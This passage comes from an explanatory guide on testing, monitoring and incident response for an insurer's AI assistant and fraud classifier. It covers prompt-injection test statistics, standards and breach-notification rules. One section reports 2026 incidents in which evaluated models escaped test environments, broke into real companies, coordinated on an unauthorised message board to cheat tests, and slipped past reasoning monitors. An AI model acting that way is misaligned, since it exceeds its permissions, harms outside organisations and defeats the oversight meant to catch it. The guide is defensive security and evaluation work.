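The insurer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of such attacks would succeed. The random check of 300 passed claims relied on the same rule.

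A limit of 0.1 per cent may still be too high. If the true rate were that high, a repair firm that sent 200 invoices with hidden instructions would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one success. To show that this chance was below 1 per cent, the insurer would need about 60,000 test attempts without a success, which would cost only $1,200 at 2 cents a call.

Making the attempts independent is much harder. Sixty thousand rewordings of ten ideas mostly test the same ten ideas, and they provide almost no reassurance about an eleventh that is different enough. Counting each idea as one trial gives a more realistic figure. Even if the ten were a random sample of the ideas attackers might have, after ten clean results attackers could still succeed with about 26 per cent of their ideas. The insurer should focus on finding new kinds of attack, and describe the result as applying only to the kinds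 it tried.

Repeating a test until it passes also makes the calculation invalid. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 attempts without a failure, but a 64 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 20 such tests. The insurer should keep the results of every run, including the failures. After fixing a flaw, it should test with new attacks as well as the one that succeeded.

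### When a test causes a breach

Testing with a copy of the real claims database creates another copy that could be stolen. Using invented customer records avoids that risk. In 2026, several AI companies disclosed a more serious problem, in which models undergoing security tests broke into outside organisations' systems.

The largest case began when OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, with their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped the isolated test environment and in July broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and credentials for its messaging platform. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI (2026) found that the models had used exposed credentials to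 enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

The models were trying to cheat on the test. Greenblatt (2026), of the research group Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents shared an unauthorised message board and that 700 joined the attack. He investigated with two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their account is a useful check on OpenAI's, but their investigation was brief and depended on the company for access.

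OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations. In the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An unreleased model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions.

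Anthropic's models could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environment, because a configuration error had left it connected. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the environment. Meta and Google had similar incidents in tests run by Irregular. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) says that Meta confirmed its model had exploited a flaw in an outside service. The news site The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that the model also altered the victim's systems. Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google says the model stopped each time before doing further damage, and Irregular says it has fixed all the known problems, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three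 Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

Anthropic's search also shows that a clean result from a large search can mislead if the search left out relevant runs. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The first search had missed it because that search left out a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

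### A safer place to test

Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, yet they attacked real systems. It first said the models believed these systems were part of the exercise, but later withdrew that explanation as too strong. When researchers edited Mythos 5's transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Telling a model that it has no internet access is therefore a poor substitute for blocking the connection.

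In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model, and keep the keys for that connection outside the environment. It also asks them to verify the isolation before every evaluation and monitor the test live, with the power to stop it. OpenAI's isolation failed even though the company had tested it. OpenAI is now building its networks so that a break-in at one supporting service doesn't by itself give access to the internet, and it plans to test those boundaries continuously.

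The insurer can apply the same lesson on a small scale. Its test copy of the assistant should contain only invented customer records, and its mail server should store messages without delivering them. A separate relay should hold the test key and forward requests to the model, so nothing in the test environment can read the key. Passwords used in the test environment should not work on the real system. Before each session, an engineer should try to reach an outside website from the test machine and confirm that the attempt fails.

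Fictional company names also need care, because two of these incidents involved a real company that shared a name with a fictional one. An invented plumber, for example, should have an email address ending in ".test", which nobody can register.

If a security firm uses AI agents to attack the insurer's systems, the contract should list the systems they may access and require that someone can stop them at any time. The agents also need permission to give up on a task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July test, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

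The monitor should watch network connections as well as the agent's explanations. When Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

### What standards and laws ask for

Customers, business partners and regulators may want more than the insurer's word that it has tested its applications. The most relevant standard is ETSI EN 304 223, a set of basic security requirements for AI systems that the European standards body ETSI announced in January 2026. It covers a system from design to retirement and requires developers to test models and applications for security before releasing them. Following it is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. Companies also set their own pass marks,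 such as the insurer's 15-minute limit for a rollback.

In the United States, NIST published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI in December 2025. The profile applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to three areas: protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. It is voluntary guidance with no certification, so a supplier cannot truthfully claim to be "NIST certified" for following it.

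Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their protections must cover poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery.

Even if this insurer sold home policies in Europe, its fraud classifier would probably fall outside Article 15. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not fraud checks on home claims. The insurer would need to reassess whether Article 15 applied if it used a model to set health premiums. For that use, the Act lets the developer assess its own compliance, so a declaration of conformity would not mean that an outsider had tested the system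 by attacking it.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, whether or not they use AI. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to release products without known exploitable flaws, list the software components inside them, test their security regularly and supply fixes. A service that customers use only through the insurer's website is probably outside the Act, but the Act could cover a phone app. It may help the insurer more as a buyer, because the insurer can ask a software supplier for test results and a promise of how long the supplier will provide fixes.

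All of these texts lead companies to produce documents, which are easy to mistake for working controls. NIST's guide to assessing the security controls of federal agencies distinguishes between examining records, interviewing staff and testing the control itself. An auditor who uses only the first two methods may learn that everyone at the insurer knows the backup policy, but not whether anyone can restore a backup.

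| Control | Evidence that a document exists | Evidence that the control works |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | A policy that requires it | The auditor picks 20 accounts from the login system's full list, and none opens with a password alone |
| Backups | A backup schedule | A dated record of a complete restore, with the time taken and the number of records |
| Cancelling leaked keys | A written procedure | The system refuses a cancelled key and still accepts its replacement |
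| Limits on the assistant's email | A diagram of the design | The application refuses a new address that the customer has not confirmed and delivers to the one on file |
| Isolation of the test environment | A network diagram | That day's failed attempts to reach the internet from inside it |

The auditor should choose the accounts and keys, because the insurer's staff might choose ones they know will pass. Each result also needs a date and the exact version tested, because a test of March's classifier is not evidence about April's. The assistant can change without any work by the insurer if the provider replaces the language model behind it, so the contract should require enough notice for the insurer to repeat the injection tests before the new model answers a customer.

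## Detecting a breach and responding to it

Testing cannot rule out every attack, so the insurer also needs to detect the ones that succeed. How much it loses will depend partly on how quickly it detects them. Equifax took about 76 days to detect its breach. Logs are the starting point for detecting attacks faster.

### What to log

An investigator needs to know who did what, when and with which key, and which customers were affected. The logs can show this without holding a second copy of the customers' data.

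| Stage | What the log records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claim form | Account, time, internet address and a hash of each uploaded file | Photographs, invoices and medical details |
| Claims database | Account, type of query, number of rows returned and their claim numbers | The contents of the rows |
| Training job | Hashes of the dataset and the code, and every outgoing connection | The claims records |
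| Release pipeline | Hash of the model, who approved it and when it went live | Keys and passwords |
| Fraud classifier | Claim number, model version, score and decision | The claim itself, which is already in the database |
| Assistant and gateway | Time, application, name of the key, customer number, tools requested and amount of data | The key itself and, after a week, the conversation |

The logs should identify customers by internal number, and the list that links numbers to names should stay on another system. If engineers need to match phone numbers across logs, an ordinary hash offers little protection, because a thief can hash all 10 billion ten-digit numbers in minutes and look for matches. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret, prevents this as long as the secret isn't stored with the logs.

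Records like these take up little space. At 500 bytes each, a year of records for 10,000 conversations a day comes to less than 2 gigabytes.

The insurer's servers should be able to add entries to the log but not change or delete them. An alarm should also sound when a server stops sending entries, because an intruder may have switched its logging off.

### Signals worth an alert

The best signal of a breach is any use of a canary credential, a planted key of the kind Dragos used to test AI providers. The resulting alert is almost always real, unless the insurer's own security scanner found and tried the key.

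A changed model hash is a fairly clear sign of a breach. The server that scores claims should recalculate the hash of its model file every hour and compare it with the signed record of the last release. A mismatch means that someone changed the file outside the release process or that an engineer skipped a step in it.

Unusual spending can reveal a stolen key, but an alert based on the daily total would be slow to catch it. The assistant normally costs about $4 an hour, and a thief working at the rate Permiso recorded would add about $31 an hour. An alert set at $12 in any hour would go off in under half an hour, but it would miss a thief who makes only a few calls a day.

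The alert limit for bulk reads should differ by account. A claims handler who opens 60 claims a day should trigger an alert at perhaps 500, but the training job reads all 10 million records every month. An intruder with the training job's credential could hide a theft among those reads, so the insurer should also monitor when the job runs and whether its machines connect to an unfamiliar address.

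The last signal is a shift in the classifier's decisions after retraining. Suppose the classifier usually flags 16 of a repair firm's 400 monthly claims, and the new version flags only 3. Chance alone would produce a count that low less than once in 10,000 times. But if the insurer checks 500 such firms every month, it should expect a false alarm about once every two years. A storm could also change the mix of claims, so an engineer should run the old and new classifiers on the same claims before suspecting poisoning.

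### What companies monitor in practice

Most published work on monitoring machine learning systems is about whether the model still performs well. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people who work on such systems, and 77 per cent said they monitored them. Security and privacy violations made up 11 per cent of the problems respondents described, compared with 38 per cent for poor model performance. Security received 8 per cent of the answers about what to monitor first, while the top answer, model performance, received only 12 per cent.

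Slowness may be a bigger problem. Forty per cent of respondents said that finding and fixing a problem took from three days to more than a week, whereas the thieves who stole keys through LiteLLM began testing them within hours. The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through LinkedIn, and some may work at companies where a separate team handles intrusions.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) is a wider review that covers 94 academic papers, tool websites and other sources. It sorts what is monitored into 15 properties, which do not include security. Attacks on a model's behaviour fall under "safety", one of the most commonly monitored properties. But an insurer that bought only a model-monitoring tool could easily miss a stolen key or a bulk read.

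None of the 94 sources covers a whole system, from data preparation through the model and its servers to the business that uses the results. Of the 78 that present a monitoring method or tool, only nine report testing it in live use, and 45 report no formal evaluation. The insurer should therefore test its own alerts, for example by using a canary credential without warning and timing the response.

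The only two kinds of automated response the review found were blocking forbidden content and retraining the model. Neither removes poisoned records from the training data.

### Why most alerts can be false

Respondents to the 2025 survey also complained of alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to alarms because so many are false. Even a very accurate detector can cause this when attacks are rare.

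Take a large service that receives one million queries a day, of which 100 are hostile. Its detector catches 99 per cent of hostile queries and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent ones. It therefore raises 99 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only 9 per cent are real. In general:

share of alerts that are real = *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of queries that are hostile, *c* is the share of those the detector catches, and *f* is the share of innocent queries it wrongly flags. At five minutes per alert, checking all 1,099 would take about 92 hours every day.

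The table shows what happens if the service changes the detector or how it uses it.

| Arrangement | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real | Hostile queries missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original detector | 99 | 1,000 | 9% | 1 |
| It catches every hostile query | 100 | 1,000 | 9% | 0 |
| It wrongly flags only 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% | 1 |
| A second, independent detector must agree | 89 | 10 | 90% | 11 |
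| The second detector often makes the same mistakes | 89 | 300 | 23% | 11 |
| The original checks only queries that try to send data out | 79 | 20 | 80% | 21 |

Catching the last hostile query barely changes the result, while cutting false alarms by nine-tenths makes half the alerts real.

The second detector in the table catches 90 per cent of hostile queries and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent ones. Combining the two detectors works well only if they make different mistakes. If both react to long messages, the second might also flag 30 per cent of the innocent queries that the first one flags, and most alerts would again be false. A better pair would be a text filter and a record of unusual database reads, since an innocent customer is unlikely to trigger both.

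For the last row, suppose that 20,000 of the queries try to send data out, including 80 of the 100 hostile ones. The detector doesn't check the other 20 hostile queries, but those can't send records to a stranger. This is a reasonable trade if theft is the main concern, but a poor one if the operators are worried about false answers.

The insurer's assistant makes only 5,000 calls a day. With the same detector and the same share of hostile queries, it would generate only five or six alerts a day, of which about 9 per cent would still be real. One person could check them all in half an hour, so the insurer can accept a higher rate of false alarms than a large provider could.

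### The first hours

Suppose that at 2:10 on a Tuesday morning, someone uses the canary credential in the insurer's training script. The engineer on call must first contain the intrusion, so she cuts the training machines off from the network. She leaves them running because shutting them down would erase their memory, which may hold the intruder's programs. If the gateway were involved, she would also switch off the assistant and send customers to staff. If the classifier had to stop, the insurer could fall back on a written rule, such as investigating every claim over $5,000 made in the first thirty days of a policy.

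She then preserves the evidence by copying the machines' memory and disks, hashing the copies and storing them where nobody can alter them. She also has to pause automatic deletion, because the insurer normally deletes conversations after a week and may destroy its rented training machines after each run.

Meanwhile a colleague revokes every credential the intruder could have read, without waiting for evidence to be collected. He does this at the issuer, such as the cloud company or the inference provider, because a key deleted from a script still works. He also has to look for accounts and keys the intruder created and end any open sessions, which can survive a password change. He should create the replacement credentials on a clean machine, since an intruder who is still on the old one could copy them.

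The next task is to find out what the intruder read. The logs show that an unfamiliar machine used the training job's credential to retrieve 40,000 claims, beginning on Saturday night. If the logs have no gaps and the intruder could not have changed them, the insurer can treat 40,000 as the number of stolen claims. Otherwise, it should assume that he read all 10 million records the credential could open.

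Engineers can then restore the system. They should rebuild the servers from known-good code, because cleaning an infected machine may leave malware behind. The code has to predate Saturday's break-in, not just Tuesday's alert, and they need to close the intruder's way in before reconnecting anything.

### Whether to trust the model

Recovering a compromised model takes more thought than replacing a stolen password. The first step is to check whether the model file still matches its signed hash. If it doesn't, but nobody has tampered with the training data or the release pipeline, the insurer can restore the signed copy without retraining.

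The insurer also has to review the claims that the false model scored. Assuming 200,000 claims a month, there would be about 60,000 if the model was in use for nine days. The restored classifier can score them again in minutes, and investigators can look at those that now score above 0.7.

The intruder may have altered the training data even if the hash matches. If he could write to the claims database before the last training run, the insurer should go back to a classifier trained before he could have gained that access. Before retraining, the insurer can compare the current dataset with an earlier saved copy and remove any changed labels and suspicious additions.

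If engineers cannot tell which records are bad, they can retrain on data from before the intrusion and accept that the classifier will miss newer kinds of fraud. Waiting until they are certain is worse, because the suspect model would keep approving payments.

If an intruder only copied the weights, the insurer's model is still sound, but a fraudster can study the copy. Nobody can revoke that copy, and retraining on nearly the same data gives a similar classifier, so the copy would remain a useful guide. The insurer would do better to add inputs the thief can't easily see or control, such as a firm's history of disputed invoices, and to investigate more randomly chosen claims that the model passed.

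Deleting a bad record from the database does not change the trained model, just as erasing a customer's data at their request does not. Suppose a simple model estimates repair costs by averaging four past claims of $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $11,000, and stores only the average, $5,000. If the $11,000 claim turns out to be fake and someone deletes it, the model still predicts $5,000 until someone recalculates the average as $3,000.

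An engineer can't subtract the fake claim's contribution from a neural network as they could from an average, because each training step starts from weights that earlier records have already shaped. Methods called machine unlearning try to remove a record's influence without full retraining. One approach divides the records among, say, 20 smaller models that vote, so that deleting one customer's record means retraining only one of them. But removing 250 poisoned records scattered at random would almost certainly mean retraining all 20. Since the insurer already retrains from scratch every month, full retraining is simpler and easier to verify.

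The insurer doesn't hold the weights of its assistant's language model, so it has to ask the provider whether the weights are affected. It can check its own systems, though. If an instruction hidden in an invoice caused the incident, that invoice may still be in storage, and the assistant could read it again after a restart.

### Notification deadlines

The insurer can't leave notification until the investigation ends, because some deadlines expire sooner. Three sets of rules could apply in late 2026.

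| Rule | Who it binds | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that decide how to use personal data covered by the law | Awareness of a personal data breach | 72 hours to tell the regulator |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule | Companies that file public reports with the SEC, mostly listed ones | A finding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors | Four business days to publish a filing |
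| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of hardware and software products sold in the EU | Awareness of an exploited flaw or severe incident in the product | 24 hours for a warning and 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a final report |

The GDPR would apply if the insurer sold policies to people in the EU. Weekends count towards the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach, but a company can send an incomplete first report and add details later. It does not have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it also has to tell the people affected without undue delay. If the breach is at the inference provider, the provider has to tell the insurer, and the insurer's 72 hours normally start then. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, so the insurer should confirm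 which version is in force when it writes its plan.

The SEC's filing period starts later, when the company determines that the breach is material. If the insurer were listed and its executives decided on a Monday that the theft was material, the filing would normally be due that Friday. The rule requires them to make that decision without unreasonable delay, so they could not postpone it to gain time. The US Attorney General can allow a later filing for national security or public safety reasons. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes a broad overhaul of disclosure requirements, with some final rules expected in early 2027, so this rule also needs checking for changes.

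The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of the Act, and they cover products already on sale. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements Are Now Live* confirms that the Act does not cover software people use only through a browser, such as the insurer's website. If the Act covers the insurer's phone app, it also covers any of the insurer's server software that the app needs to work.

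According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, a newly discovered flaw that nobody has exploited does not trigger the duty to report, while an attack on the channel that delivers a product's security updates is an example of a severe incident, which does. The reporting period starts once the manufacturer, after a prompt first assessment, is reasonably certain that a flaw has been exploited or a severe incident has occurred. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited flaw, or a month after the 72-hour notice for a severe incident. Manufacturers also have to tell affected users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*.

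Before the 24-hour deadline starts, the insurer should set up an account for this filing and work out which national response team should receive it. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that manufacturers file through a single website and choose the team themselves. A report sent to the wrong team may be invalid.

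An American insurer must also follow state laws on notifying customers and insurance regulators. New York's financial regulator, for example, requires the companies it supervises to report many incidents within 72 hours. The response plan should list every applicable deadline and name one person who decides whether to notify, a procedure that Yahoo lacked.

### The review

Within a couple of weeks, the team should reconstruct the times of the first entry, the first sign in the logs, the alert, the containment and the revocation of the last key. In this case, more than two days passed between Saturday's first bulk read and Tuesday's alert. The insurer logged the unfamiliar machine but had no alert for it, so it should add one, make someone responsible for it and repeat the theft on a test system to check that the alert goes off. It should also raise the likelihood score for this attack in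 its ranking of threats, now that it has experienced one.
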